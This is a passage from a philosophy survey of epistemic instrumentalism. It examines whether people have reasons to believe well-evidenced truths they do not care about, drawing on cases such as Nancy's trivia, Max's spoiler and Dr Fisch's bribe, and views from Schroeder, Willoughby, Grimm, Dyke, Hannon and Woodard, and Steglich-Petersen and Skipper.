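| Rational beliefs would serve the goal of truth, whether or not the person has it | Yes | Only if it serves one of her actual goals |
| Reasons to comply come only from a person's epistemic goals, case by case | Left open | No |
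| Reasons to comply come from any of her goals, case by case | Left open | Only if it serves some other goal |
| Reasons to comply come from the benefits of a general policy | Left open | Yes, if those benefits give her a reason in each case |

Instrumentalists can give different answers about rationality and reasons. Papineau (1999), for example, can call Nancy's belief correct by the standards of truth-seeking and add that she has no reason to care.

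A universal instrumentalist claims that everyone has a reason to follow epistemic norms. So if she can't show that Nancy has the goal of truth, she has to show either that believing the fact about Delaware serves one of Nancy's other goals, or that a general policy of following the evidence gives Nancy a reason to believe it even when the belief itself doesn't serve those goals.

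## Could every trivial truth turn out to be useful?

Nancy has no wish to know Delaware's official beverage, but believing what her friend says about it might help her get something else she wants. Mark Schroeder's theory of reasons implies that almost any truth has some chance of being useful like this. Adam Leite suggests that following the evidence is useful as a general policy, even though it doesn't help in every case. If either is right, a universal instrumentalist can say that Nancy has a reason to believe her friend.

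### How often is nothing at stake?

Willoughby rejects both ideas in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, though he is an instrumentalist himself. But he also thinks critics exaggerate how often people have nothing to gain from a true belief. He takes a case from Côté-Bouchard in which Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and wants to watch the repeat tonight without knowing how it ends. A colleague who thinks Max has seen it shouts that a certain character dies. The colleague has never misled him, so Max has strong evidence for something he would rather not believe.

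Most people in Max's position would still have some practical reason to believe the colleague, because they wouldn't want to upset him by doubting his word. Someone who didn't mind upsetting him might still not want to seem weird, or might want a promotion or an invitation to a party. A critic can stipulate that Max has none of these goals, but Max would then be unlike anyone we know.

These goals give Max a reason to act as if he believed his colleague, but he could do that by nodding, and instrumentalists need a use for the belief itself. Kelly's own example is also harder to handle this way, since he could be alone when he looks at the photographs of Russell, with nobody there to upset.

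### Schroeder's slight chances

In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2007) defends the view that all of a person's reasons come from her desires. On his account, a fact is a reason for her to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something she wants. If Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley dislikes it, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away.

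Other reasons don't seem to vary like this. If Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her. McPherson's *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism* explains how Schroeder tries to base such reasons on desires. Schroeder loosens the idea of promoting a desire, so that the same action can promote some desire or other of every possible person, even if no one desire is common to everybody. Kornblith did something similar when he tied epistemic norms to having any goals at all.

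Schroeder loosens the idea a great deal. He thinks that if you want to get home on time, you have a reason to do anything that has "some chance" of getting you there. By this standard, Max has a reason to believe his colleague if there is some chance that the ending will matter to him later. Willoughby suggests that Max's crush might want to talk about it, or that he might be asked about it in a radio competition.

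Schroeder also argues that mistakes can spread. Mary wants a new pair of shoes, and he thinks that being right about any subject promotes this desire, because our beliefs are so connected that an error about anything could end up preventing her from getting the shoes. Suppose Mary believes that Jupiter has only four moons, but a reliable almanac lists dozens. To keep her belief, she has to think the almanac is wrong. If she decides that it is unreliable in general, she may also ignore its list of public holidays, go to the shoe shop on a day when it is closed and miss the last pair in her size, even if nobody ever asks her about Jupiter.

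### Useful mistakes

Falsehoods can turn out to be useful too. McPherson imagines that your keys are in the kitchen but you wrongly believe that Amy has them. If you also wrongly believe that Amy is in the kitchen, you will go there and find your keys. You wouldn't go there if you knew that she was far away. So if an error about anything might keep Mary from getting her shoes, it might also help her get them.

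McPherson thinks that Schroeder's view threatens to give everyone a reason to do everything. There is some chance that scratching your ear, running the other way or trying to drive your car off a cliff will get you home on time. The problem arises whether the chances are subjective or objective. If they are a person's own credences, the standard advice is to give a credence of 0 only to logical falsehoods. If they are physical chances, there is always a minute chance of a "quantum miracle".

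Schroeder could reply that a fact is a reason for an action only if it explains why the action promotes a desire, and that Katie's need explains why helping her promotes a desire but not why harming her does. McPherson conjectures that if the notion of explanation is loose enough to connect Katie's need with everyone's desires, her need will also count as a reason to harm her.

This seems less convincing for beliefs. If Nancy's friend is very reliable and tells her that the drink is milk, believing that it is milk is much more likely to help her than believing that it is orange juice. Evidence favours one belief over its rivals, but Katie's need doesn't obviously favour helping her over harming her unless we already care about her.

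Kelly thinks he would have strong reasons to believe that Russell was left-handed, but a slight chance that a belief will prove useful seems to give only a slight reason to hold it. Schroeder may have an answer, because he doesn't simply equate a reason's weight with how far an action promotes a desire. He explains it by how much weight it is correct to place on the reason, and explains that by appeal to reasons that everyone shares. McPherson finds this account attractive, but it works only if there are such shared reasons, and he doubts that Schroeder can get them from desires without getting reasons for everything.

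In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2010) calls the book a "possibility proof" that a theory like his is defensible. If McPherson is right, even this modest aim is in doubt, because Schroeder hasn't described a notion of promotion that gives everyone the reasons we recognise without also giving them countless others.

### Why do we notice only some slight reasons?

Willoughby doubts that a trivial truth has even a slight chance of being useful in every possible case. Max might care only about getting through the day and watching his show, and an all-powerful god might ensure that his beliefs affect neither. But Willoughby's main objection applies even if there is always such a chance.

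Flouting the evidence also has some chance of helping you, so by Schroeder's standard you have a reason to flout it. Willoughby adds that you would have a reason to swing a running chainsaw around your head. We don't ordinarily think people have these reasons, although many philosophers think Max has a reason to believe his colleague. So Schroeder's theory implies that we are right about Max but wrong in a vast number of other cases.

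The theory also needs to explain why we notice the slight reasons to follow the evidence but overlook other slight reasons. Slightness can't explain the difference, because both kinds of reason are slight. Willoughby argues that whatever does explain it will also explain our judgement about Max, which makes the slight chances redundant.

As Willoughby summarizes it, Schroeder's explanation is that reasons a person has simply because she is engaged in some task are especially important. Anyone who has beliefs is engaged in believing, and that alone gives her reasons to follow the evidence, but not to flout it. Willoughby replies that if believing is enough to give Max a reason, it doesn't matter whether the belief also has a slight chance of being useful.

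This reply may be too quick, because on Schroeder's theory every reason comes from a desire. Perhaps the task of believing only makes certain reasons important, and the slight chances of usefulness are still needed to supply those reasons. But Schroeder would then have to explain, in terms of desires, why the task makes them so important for someone like Nancy, who doesn't care about the answer.

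An instrumentalist could also say that the two kinds of slight reason aren't equally strong. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that a radio quiz will offer Nancy $1,000 for naming Delaware's official beverage, and that her friend is right 95% of the time. Believing him is worth 0.095 cents to her on average, and believing it is some other drink is worth at most 0.005 cents. This fits Levinstein's point that if you might face any possible decision, however unlikely, the credence your evidence supports has the highest expected payoff.

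The difference is still less than a tenth of a cent, too little to explain why Nancy seems to have a strong reason to believe her friend. A better explanation is that following the evidence is usually very useful, and we carry our judgement over to cases where it isn't. Willoughby accepts this, and calls the judgement "an efficient if mistaken overgeneralisation". This explanation works even if Nancy has no chance of winning the quiz.

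### Leite's policy and Kelly's answer

In his 2007 reply to Kelly, Leite distinguished what the evidence supports from what a person has reason to believe. In 2008 he added that forming a belief is something a person does, and that on many subjects it would be pointless, even with strong evidence. But the instrumentalist still has to explain why Kelly's verdict about Russell seems right.

In the 2007 reply, which Willoughby quotes, Leite explains that people satisfy more of their goals overall if they accept a system of norms that counts believing on good evidence as "epistemically laudable". Under these norms, a belief can be laudable even when the believer has no good instrumental reason to hold it. Willoughby notes that Leite isn't an instrumentalist, but that Kornblith holds a similar view.

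Leite formulates the claim as one about praise. A maths teacher might be right to praise pupils for checking every answer, because pupils are bad at telling which answers need checking. It doesn't follow that a pupil who is certain that two and two make four has a reason to check. Leite's proposal could explain why we approve of Nancy's belief, but a universal instrumentalist needs to show that Nancy has a reason to hold it.

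In *Evidence and Normativity*, Kelly responds to Leite's separation of evidence from reasons. As Brössel and colleagues explain, an instrumentalist who separates them needs a notion of evidence that doesn't already include reasons to believe, but that gives a person a reason once she has the right goal. Kelly agrees that some notions of evidence don't include reasons. On one such notion, a rash is evidence of a disease if 95% of people with the rash have the disease. But suppose you have the rash, want to know whether you are ill, and have never heard of the connection. You have the evidence and the goal, but no reason to believe that you are ill.

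An instrumentalist could add that you must know about the connection. But if you also know that you walked through nettles this morning, the 95% figure isn't the one to rely on. It is hard to say which figure matters without saying which one you ought to rely on, and that "ought" is what the instrumentalist hoped to explain.

Kelly admits that he hasn't proved that no suitable notion exists, but he says he doesn't know of one and thinks instrumentalists have to produce it. Brössel and colleagues take up this challenge by proposing that evidence gives people reasons relative to the goal of truth. But they don't claim that everyone has that goal, so their view doesn't help universal instrumentalists.

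### Does the policy pay in the case at hand?

An instrumentalist might go further than Leite and say that the general policy gives Nancy a reason to believe her friend. Willoughby answers with a dilemma adapted from an objection to rule consequentialism. If following the policy serves Nancy's goals in this case, she has an ordinary instrumental reason, and the appeal to a policy adds nothing. If following it doesn't serve her goals, any reason she has to follow it isn't instrumental.

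Brad Hooker defends rule consequentialism by pointing out that people need rules they can use. "Help an eighty-three-year-old woman named Mabel across the street" is easier to apply than "maximise the good" but rarely comes up. So the best rules will be familiar ones like "don't lie", and Hooker thinks we have some reason to follow them even when breaking one would do more good. Willoughby thinks instrumentalists can't say the same about beliefs, because the reason would then come from the rule and not from its usefulness.

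A defender of the policy could object that the reason still depends on goals, since it would disappear if the policy stopped serving those goals overall. We could call such a reason indirectly instrumental. But instrumentalism is attractive partly because it explains why anyone should care about epistemic norms. If Nancy can see that she would gain nothing by following the policy this time, and that an exception would do no harm, her goals don't explain why she should follow it.

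She might think an exception would do harm, because each time she ignores good evidence she becomes more likely to ignore it again. Willoughby finds this the most promising version of the policy reply. It gives her an ordinary instrumental reason to follow the evidence, and that reason applies to almost any belief.

He tests it by changing the story about Max, who is now about to die and has good evidence of this. Max's working day ends in a minute, he lives next door, and all he wants is to finish work and watch his show without knowing the ending. If he believes his colleague, he may be slightly more likely to follow the evidence next time, but it is extremely unlikely that anything important will depend on a next time. Blowing a raspberry now might also help him on some later occasion when he should blow one, and nobody thinks this gives him a reason to do it now. So the instrumentalist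 again has to explain why we notice one slight reason and ignore the other.

Max still has some choices to make. He has to get home and turn on the right channel at the right time, and he might fail if he started to distrust reliable sources in general. But doubting one remark about a television character is unlikely to make him distrust the clock, while believing the remark is very likely to spoil the only thing he wants.

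### Habits that are hard to switch off

Willoughby's Max can apparently decide whether to believe his colleague. Real people have much less control over their beliefs, and being selective may take them a lot of effort.

Suppose that someone comes across 100 claims a day, of which five matter to her. Forming a belief about a claim from her evidence takes 0.01 units of effort, and having no belief about a claim that matters is as bad for her as spending 10 units. If she always forms the belief, she spends 1 unit a day. Suppose she could instead check whether each claim matters, using 0.005 units each time, and ignore those that don't. She would then spend only 0.55 units a day, 0.5 on checking and 0.05 on the five beliefs. But if she wrongly ignored one in twenty of the claims that matter, she would also lose 2.5 units a day on average. She does better with the general habit of forming beliefs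 from her evidence, although 95 of her 100 beliefs gain her nothing.

This is a good instrumental reason to have the habit. If the habit is so fixed that she can't make exceptions, Willoughby's dilemma doesn't arise, because it begins with a choice about whether to follow the norm in a particular case. We can then assess only the habit itself, which serves her goals overall.

But a useful habit doesn't give a person a reason every time it operates. People are better off because they blink when something flies at their eyes. Someone may also blink when a ball seems to fly out of a 3D film, but the ball on the screen gives her no reason to blink. Similarly, Nancy may be unable to stop herself believing her friend, and be better off that way, without having a reason to believe this particular thing he says.

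The defence is better if she can make exceptions only with effort. Max might have to struggle to doubt a colleague who has never misled him, and the struggle could spoil his evening as much as knowing the ending would. He would then have a reason to believe his colleague that doesn't depend on a remote chance. This reason would also distinguish believing the colleague from blowing raspberries, since Max can refrain from blowing one without a struggle.

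However, bad habits can be just as hard to resist. A gambler who has seen black come up ten times may be unable to shake the feeling that red is due. If the effort of resisting a belief gives a person a reason to have it, the gambler has a reason to believe that red is due, even though the ten blacks are no evidence for it. An instrumentalist can say that her habit, unlike Max's, is a bad one. But then the reason comes from the merits of the habit, not from the effort of resisting it now, and Willoughby's dilemma returns.

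The effort could also disappear while the evidence stayed the same. If Max had a pill that would painlessly remove his belief and do nothing else, keeping it would save him no effort. His colleague's testimony would be as reliable as before, and if Kelly is right, Max's reason for the belief would be just as strong.

### Usefulness in every possible case

Willoughby also discusses a proposal by Côté-Bouchard that relies on a goal every agent must have. On this proposal, being an agent involves aiming to act for genuine reasons, and following the evidence generally helps people do that. Willoughby objects that people rarely mention having such a goal, whereas they complain at once if something stops them breathing.

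This seems a little unfair. Someone who runs for a train because she misread the timetable will be annoyed to find that she had no reason to run. But the goal doesn't help with Nancy's case, because it gives her a use for true beliefs only where she might act on them. If Côté-Bouchard answers that following the evidence generally promotes the goal, Willoughby's dilemma applies again.

Willoughby doubts that any reply of this kind will succeed, because almost no rule or tool is useful in every circumstance. Following the rules of Twister doesn't help you plan a typical funeral, and a knife doesn't help you lead a relaxing meditation. We should expect the usefulness of epistemic norms to be limited too. We can also imagine aliens whose only goal is to violate them. Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, similarly points out that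 if the reason to follow the evidence depends on people's individual interests, we shouldn't expect everyone to have it.

The main evidence that everyone has such a reason is our judgement about people like Max. Willoughby thinks this judgement becomes less trustworthy as the cases become stranger. Critics of instrumentalism depend on it too, but only to support the claim that epistemic reasons aren't instrumental, which isn't especially unlikely to begin with. Universal instrumentalists need it to show that following the evidence is useful even to a dying man who would lose the one thing he wants by doing so.

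## Could the relevant goals belong to a community, or be goals an agent ought to have?

Max, who is dying, gains nothing by believing his colleague about the television character. But the people around him are better off if everyone follows the evidence, and he may have reason to care about things he doesn't care about. Some instrumentalists therefore look beyond a person's present desires to the goals of her community or those she ought to have.

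### Facts that matter to someone else

Kelly says that none of his goals depend on whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, points out that we would still criticise Kelly if he guessed at random that Humphrey was one, and looks for the explanation in other people's needs. Humphrey's biographer cares a great deal about the answer and might rely on Kelly for it.

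Even dull facts can matter to someone. The 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory matters to the person checking the directory for mistakes, and the number of specks of dust on a desk might matter to someone testing a way to keep dust off. Since nobody can predict what others will need to know, Grimm thinks we have an obligation to be good sources of information on every subject.

This also helps explain why truth differs from other standards for belief, such as comfort. Other people may need your beliefs to be true, but they rarely need them to comfort you. Suppose you think carefully, conclude that God doesn't exist, and become miserable. Your belief does badly by the standard of comfort, but Grimm thinks nobody can fairly blame you for that. If you had reached the same conclusion by guessing, we would think you ought to reconsider it.

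Grimm compares truth with clean water. In his example, a valet follows you everywhere with all the water you will ever want, so when you cross a bridge over a lake, you have no use for the water below. You would still deserve blame for dumping a barrel of sludge into it, even if you had some reason to think that nobody would miss that particular water, because other people's needs are unpredictable and pollution spreads.

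The lake comparison explains what is wrong with a random guess, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to believe something. Kelly can avoid misleading Russell's biographer by having no opinion, just as someone can keep sludge out of a lake without adding water. Grimm takes no stand on when people ought to seek out information. If Kelly has already seen good photographs of Russell writing with his left hand, he could help the biographer by believing what they show, but he could help almost as much by remembering and describing them.

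Grimm traces the obligation to a moral duty to help other people with their projects, and admits that the source of this duty is puzzling too. His account therefore won't satisfy an instrumentalist who wants to do without categorical reasons. She would still have to explain why someone who doesn't care about other people's projects has a reason to help with them.

### From a group's aim to a member's reason

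Michelle Dyke proposed in 2021 that epistemic reasons come from the aims of the groups people belong to. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, sets out Dyke's view as four conditions. A person has an epistemic reason to believe something if she belongs to a community, the community has an epistemic aim, its members would best achieve that aim by following certain standards, and following them would mean having that belief.

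Suppose a juror doesn't care who committed the crime. The jury still aims to find out, and it will do best if its members give more weight to independent witnesses than to their own hunches. Two such witnesses say the defendant was in another city. By Dyke's conditions, the juror has a reason to believe them, regardless of her own goals. Dyke counts society as a whole as a group of this kind, so her view could also cover people who belong to no jury or laboratory.

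The conditions don't explain why the jury's aim should give the juror a reason. If she had joined a tennis club only to use its café, the club's aim of winning the league wouldn't seem to give her a reason to practise her serve. Hannon and Woodard report in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity* that Willoughby and others have raised this objection against Dyke. Hannon and Woodard try to avoid it by starting from how communities enforce their norms.

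People need true beliefs and can't find everything out alone, so they rely on what others tell them. But others are often tempted to settle for too little evidence, or to believe what they would like to be true. Hannon and Woodard draw on Sinan Dogramaci's idea that shared rules for forming beliefs make it safer to rely on others. If I know that you draw conclusions from evidence as I do, I can trust your conclusion without going through your evidence myself. So people teach one another the rules, and they call people who break the rules irrational and trust them less.

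This practice applies to Max whatever he wants. Hannon and Woodard write that epistemic norms are "in force because they are enforced". Max's colleagues can hold him to the rules, and they have good reason to, because they need each other's testimony.

They add, following Bernard Williams, that the practice works better if people come to value accuracy for its own sake. Someone who followed the evidence only when it served their goals would be an unreliable source whenever it didn't. This would explain why people rarely think of epistemic norms as useful devices, even if that is what the norms are.

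Hannon and Woodard accept that their account so far explains why others would criticise Max for ignoring good evidence, but not why he has a reason to follow it. They think Max ought to believe his colleague, but deny that everyone who ought to do something has a reason to do it. They expect cases where someone lacks such a reason to be very rare, because almost everyone has some use for true beliefs, good habits or other people's trust.

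Hannon and Woodard also try to explain why it seems natural to say that such a person does have a reason. We may be urging him to improve, much as we might tell a nervous student that she will do well in her exam even if we don't believe it. We can also criticise people who lack the reasons we wish they had. Williams imagined a man who is nasty to his wife and cares about nothing that would move him to treat her better. Hannon and Woodard think we can condemn him without claiming that he has a reason to change.

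Most people do have a reason to avoid criticism, but others can criticise Kelly only for what they know about. If he looks at the photographs of Russell in private and ignores what they show, nobody will trust him any less.

### Hermits, bad aims and private doubts

Suppose a hermit who will never speak to anyone again finds a reliable biography of Russell in her hut. Nobody will rely on her beliefs about Russell, so the community's need for good testimony gives her no reason to believe what the biography says. Hannon and Woodard could reply that we would still criticise her for believing the opposite, because she grew up with our rules.

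It is harder to say this about someone who has always lived alone. If he sees a field of fresh, untracked snow, he seems to have a reason to believe no deer has crossed it. If he is hunting, an ordinary instrumentalist can say that the belief serves his own goals. If he isn't, his case is like Kelly's, and there is no community to supply the missing goal. Gélineau thinks social accounts have no satisfying answer to what isolated people should believe, and concludes that epistemic reasons hold for everyone, not just for members of a group.

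Groups can also have bad aims. Gélineau imagines a think tank that wants to defend the claim that human activity isn't a significant cause of climate change. Its researchers will do this best by dogmatically resisting the evidence. If epistemic reasons came from the group's aims, the researchers would have epistemic reasons to resist the evidence.

Dyke could answer that this isn't an epistemic aim, because nobody who achieved it would be better informed. Gélineau replies that she would then need to explain what makes an aim epistemic. She could also say that bad aims don't create reasons. He accepts this but thinks the same problem arises for good aims. His example is a drug company whose researchers are more likely to find a cure if they are confident of success, although they have strong evidence that they will fail. This example seems weaker, because finding a cure is a practical aim,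 and Dyke can say that the researchers have a practical reason to be confident, not an epistemic one.

Gélineau's best case concerns reliable testimony, the aim that Hannon and Woodard rely on. A community has beliefs about the cosmos that don't fit the evidence but hold the community together. If its members followed the evidence, they would abandon these beliefs, many of the most reliable people would leave, and those who remained would have worse sources of information. So the rules that best protect reliable testimony in this community include an exception for beliefs about the cosmos. He thinks social instrumentalists must say that the members ought to keep these beliefs, which are plainly unjustified.

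The case is contrived, since careless thinking about one subject usually makes people less reliable about others. But Hannon and Woodard can't dismiss it for that reason alone, because they think we should judge epistemic norms by their usefulness. They could accept that these rules are right for that community, and say that the beliefs seem unjustified to us because we judge them by our own rules. They would then have to accept that following the evidence is only one of the practices that could have had this authority.

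Gélineau also argues that a community may not need its members to believe anything. Mr Martin teaches biology and knows the evidence for evolution, but he privately believes that God created the earth a few thousand years ago. He still teaches evolution well, and his students learn as much as they would from a teacher who believed it. He therefore serves the community's need for reliable information, yet he isn't believing as he should.

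One could reply that Mr Martin is weakening habits that his community relies on. This is like Willoughby's suggestion that ignoring the evidence once makes Max slightly more likely to do it again. But the effect may be tiny in a man who has kept one belief separate from his teaching for years.

Finally, some facts will never matter to anybody. Suppose you notice that a wall has a row of twelve tiles just before a demolition crew knocks it down. Grimm could say that someone might still need to know this, but that gives you only the kind of slight reason that Willoughby found too weak in Schroeder's theory. Hannon and Woodard have a better answer, which is that people can't tell in advance which facts will matter, so a community does well to have a rule that covers every fact. But as with Leite's policy, it doesn't follow that you have a reason to obey the rule when you know that nothing depends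 on the fact in question.

Some instrumentalists think the turn to communities was a mistake, and that cases of indifference, such as Nancy's, and cases of avoidance, such as Max's, are separate problems. They think individual instrumentalism can deal with both by appealing to the claim that people don't choose their beliefs. This may explain why Nancy and Max will believe what they hear, but as with useful habits in general, the instrumentalist still has to show that either of them has a reason to believe it.

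### Goals that a person ought to have

The other way to make reasons to believe less dependent on present desires is to say that these reasons come from the goals people have reason to pursue. Cowie defended a version of this view in 2014 and Steglich-Petersen another in 2018. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper develop the view in detail in *Instrumental reasons for belief*.

They doubt that evidence always gives people a reason to believe, since evidence supports endless trivial claims, such as that either the earth isn't flat or the number of tables in Shanghai is odd. Instead, they think evidence limits what we may believe, so that, roughly, a person may believe something only if her evidence supports it well enough. Whether she has a positive reason to believe it also depends on whether she has reason to care about the question.

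They explain the positive reasons with a general principle about means and ends from Niko Kolodny. If you have reason to pursue an aim, and a step has some chance of helping you achieve it, you have a reason to take that step. The reason is stronger if you have more reason to pursue the aim, or if the step is more likely to work. When the aim is a true belief about some question, one possible step is to believe a particular answer, and the evidence determines how likely that is to work.

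In Steglich-Petersen's lawn kit example, this means that even a gardener who doesn't care about the environment has a reason to believe a test showing that the chemical is harmful, because he ought to find out whether it is before he sprays it.

Suppose his reason to have a true belief about the chemical has a weight of 10, and his reason to avoid a false one has a weight of 20. The simplest way to combine these with the evidence is to multiply each weight by the probability of that result and subtract the second from the first. If the chemical is 90% likely to be harmful, believing that it is scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Having no opinion scores 0, because it gives him neither a true belief nor a false one.

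| Probability that the chemical is harmful | Believe it is harmful | Believe it is harmless | Have no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | −17 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

With these weights, the gardener should believe that the chemical is harmful only if the probability is above two thirds. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper assume that avoiding error matters more than gaining truth, because otherwise he should form a belief as soon as the evidence slightly favors one side. They admit that this assumption needs an explanation, but say that other theories need one too.

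The numbers in the table are also relevant to McGrath's earlier complaint that someone with weak evidence who desperately wants to know would have a strong reason to believe. If the question became a hundred times more important, every number would be a hundred times larger. At a probability of 0.6, the gardener would then have a stronger reason to have no opinion. But at 0.7, he would have a stronger reason to believe that the chemical is harmful than someone with much better evidence has for a belief about a less important question. McGrath's objection therefore still applies whenever the evidence is good enough for belief.

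Steglich-Petersen and Skipper reply that people usually leave the goal out when they talk about reasons. If you warn a climber that he might fall, you don't add that he has reason to stay alive. In the same way, we call the test result a reason to believe that the chemical is harmful, and leave out the reason to care. So when we compare the strength of two people's reasons, we tend to compare only their evidence.

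On this view, Nancy has no reason to believe that Delaware's official beverage is milk unless she has some reason to care. The people Müller and Díaz surveyed, however, tended to agree that she ought to believe it. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper consider a similar case, in which a friend recites trivial facts to you. They accept that something would have gone wrong if you didn't believe him, because people naturally form beliefs in response to evidence and generally benefit from doing so. But they think the problem would be that a useful disposition had failed to work, not that you had ignored a reason.

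They also need to explain why Nancy isn't permitted to believe that the drink is orange juice. They suggest that every belief comes with the aim of being true, and that it is incoherent to have that aim without taking what you think are the necessary means to it. They allow that the aim might only be a function of some part of the mind. But a function doesn't seem to be enough. If Kelly is right that the function of his heart isn't one of his own goals, then a person whose belief fails to fulfil its function needn't be incoherent.

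### Weighing evidence against money

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper use the same account to compare evidence with practical benefits, a comparison that Worsnip's example of the man who might lose his job left unsettled. In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, they imagine a fisherman, Dr Fisch, who has good evidence that the herring will arrive early this year. A billionaire offers him $1,000,000 if he can get himself to believe that it will arrive late. Berker thinks that epistemic and practical reasons can't combine into one verdict about what Dr Fisch ought to believe.

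They reply that it is a mistake to weigh the evidence directly against the money, because the evidence is only part of a reason. The other part is Dr Fisch's reason to want the truth about the herring. Someone deciding whether to work overtime would make a similar mistake if she compared only the chance of earning a pay rise by staying with the chance of having time with her family by going home, and ignored how much each matters. So Dr Fisch may do best to believe that the herring will arrive late if he desperately needs money, and early if he is determined to become fisherman of the year.

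In the gardener's case, at a probability of 0.9, a reward for believing that the chemical is harmless would have to be worth more than 24, the difference between 7 and −17, to favour that belief. But for a question that hardly matters, such as Russell's handedness, the weights might be 0.01 and 0.02. A reward worth 0.03 would then be enough to favour believing that he was right-handed, despite a 90% chance that he wasn't.

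Steglich-Petersen and Skipper accept this result but expect it to be rare in practice, because making yourself believe something against the evidence takes effort and may damage your ability to form true beliefs about other things. Kelly can accept that a small reward could sometimes settle what it is best to believe. He would object that the reason to believe that Russell was left-handed was strong before anyone offered a reward, whereas on this account it was slight all along.

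The account does avoid a difficulty that Berker raises for theories that weigh practical reasons against only the attitude the evidence favours. Suppose something terrible will happen if the gardener believes that the chemical is harmful. If his evidence is evenly balanced, it favours having no opinion, and he should have none. If his evidence that it is harmful becomes much stronger, it favours only the belief he must avoid. Such a theory then gives him no reason to prefer having no opinion to believing that the chemical is harmless, so stronger evidence of harm would make it acceptable to believe that there was none. In the table, every attitude has its own score, and having no opinion scores higher than believing that the chemical is harmless, by 5 when the evidence is balanced and by 17 when harm is 90% likely.

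### Do we believe for the sake of a goal?

In a separate article, McGrath argues that instrumentalists do a poor job of explaining how people base their beliefs on reasons. You see the rain pouring down and conclude that the picnic will be cancelled. An estate agent reads a client's financial statements and concludes that the client can't afford a house. You and the agent each believe something for a reason, and this may be part of what makes your beliefs justified. But if instrumentalists are right, the rain gives you a reason only if you have, or ought to have, the goal of knowing about the picnic.

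When you look out of the window, you think about the rain, not about the value of having a true belief about the picnic. An instrumentalist can answer that people often pursue goals they aren't thinking about. A climber who moves away from loose rock does it to stay alive, although he is thinking only of the rock.

But if the climber stopped caring whether he lived, he might stay where he was, whereas you would still conclude from the rain that the picnic was off even if you stopped caring about it. So your belief doesn't seem to depend on your goal in the way the climber's movement depends on his.

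Steglich-Petersen and Skipper deny that the beliefs we form automatically are always responses to reasons. They could therefore say that if someone who plans to go to the picnic believes that it is off, she believes this for a reason, while someone with no reason to care merely comes to believe it. But both look at the same rain and draw the same conclusion in the same way, so it is hard to see why only one of them would be believing for a reason.

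## What follows if some epistemic norms give no reason when nothing is at stake?

A modest instrumentalist can agree with Kelly that none of his goals depend on which hand Russell wrote with, and conclude that Kelly has no reason to believe the truth about it. She then has to explain why he seems to have one, and show that people can still reason about how to get what they want if evidence has no authority of its own.

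### False beliefs that do no harm

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau considers an objection to his own view. Something seems to go wrong whenever someone believes a falsehood, even if the mistake does no moral, personal or aesthetic harm, so there seems to be a separate, epistemic way of going wrong. Papineau says he could reply that avoiding false beliefs always has some ordinary value, or that believing falsely isn't always wrong. He prefers the second reply.

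None of his decisions will ever depend on the names of the kings of ancient Assyria, so he thinks there is nothing wrong with his having false opinions about them if he keeps those opinions to himself. He says the same about John, who resembles the elderly man in his earlier paper. John has an untreatable cancer but feels well and doesn't take the simple test for it. His false belief about his health spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anybody.

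We would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau replies that in doing so we presuppose that avoiding falsehood is valuable, much as we presuppose that winning is valuable when we judge chess moves. Suppose you don't care whether you win a chess game, and winning would badly upset your opponent. Saving your queen may be your best move, but Papineau denies that you ought to make it.

### A goal like health

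In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) also accepts that epistemic norms sometimes have no force, but tries to explain why their force seems constant. Most instrumental reasons depend on your situation. You may have a reason to take a walk when you are stressed, but not when you are trying to fall asleep. If you see a cat on a mat, however, you seem to have a reason to believe it is there, no matter how tired you are.

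Willoughby compares following epistemic norms to being healthy. Some people value health for its own sake, but it also helps everyone else with whatever they want to do, from building a career to dunking a basketball. He calls health an "embedded" goal because achieving it promotes so many others. Health gives people steadier reasons than a passing desire does. Even on an evening when he doesn't feel like walking, he has a reason to walk because it is good for his health.

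People can have embedded goals without knowing it. A child playing his first game of chess may not know that castling exists, but castling would help him win, so Willoughby counts it among the child's embedded goals. This helps with a difficulty Lockard raised for instrumentalists. Young children and animals seem able to have rational and irrational beliefs, but they probably lack the concept of truth, so they can't want to believe what is true. On Willoughby's account, their beliefs can be rational or irrational without that desire.

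Earlier instrumentalists usually picked one way in which following the evidence is useful and tried to show that it is useful in that way in every case. Willoughby instead relies on many uses together, any of which may be absent in a particular case. A typical person wants others to trust her, has plans that depend on accurate predictions, and will later have goals she hasn't thought of yet.

Even a deeply embedded goal doesn't give everyone a reason all the time. Someone in unending agony who wants only for the pain to stop may have no reason to stay healthy. Yet we tell people to eat vegetables without adding "if you want to be healthy", because the advice is almost always good. He thinks we overgeneralise about evidence in the same way, and that the only harm this does is to produce some bad philosophy.

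Willoughby applies this to an idealised version of Max, whose only goal is to believe that the television character survived. Suppose this Max hears his colleague's remark and believes that he has no evidence of the character's death. Willoughby says Max is neither epistemically rational nor epistemically irrational. We can say that Max's belief doesn't meet the standard that people with ordinary goals have reason to meet, but that standard has no authority over him.

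Willoughby distrusts the contrary judgement partly because the case is strange. Perhaps nobody has ever had just one goal. "Epistemic reason" is also a technical term, so a judgement about whether this Max has an epistemic reason is much less secure than the judgement that you have hands.

These points are persuasive about the idealised Max, but less so about Kelly, a real person with ordinary goals. Since Kelly has the embedded goal of following epistemic norms, Willoughby's theory seems to give him a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed. But believing it helps with none of the other goals that make following the norms worthwhile. Earning money is also an embedded goal, because money buys so many things. If you find a banknote you know nobody will ever accept, the general usefulness of money gives you no reason to pick it up. Similarly, the general usefulness of following epistemic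 norms seems to give you no reason to believe a truth you know you will never use.

The effort of resisting evidence doesn't explain Kelly's reason, just as it didn't explain Max's. Willoughby therefore has to say that we overgeneralise about ordinary people too, and he can't support this by saying that they are strange.

### Correct beliefs and beliefs one ought to have

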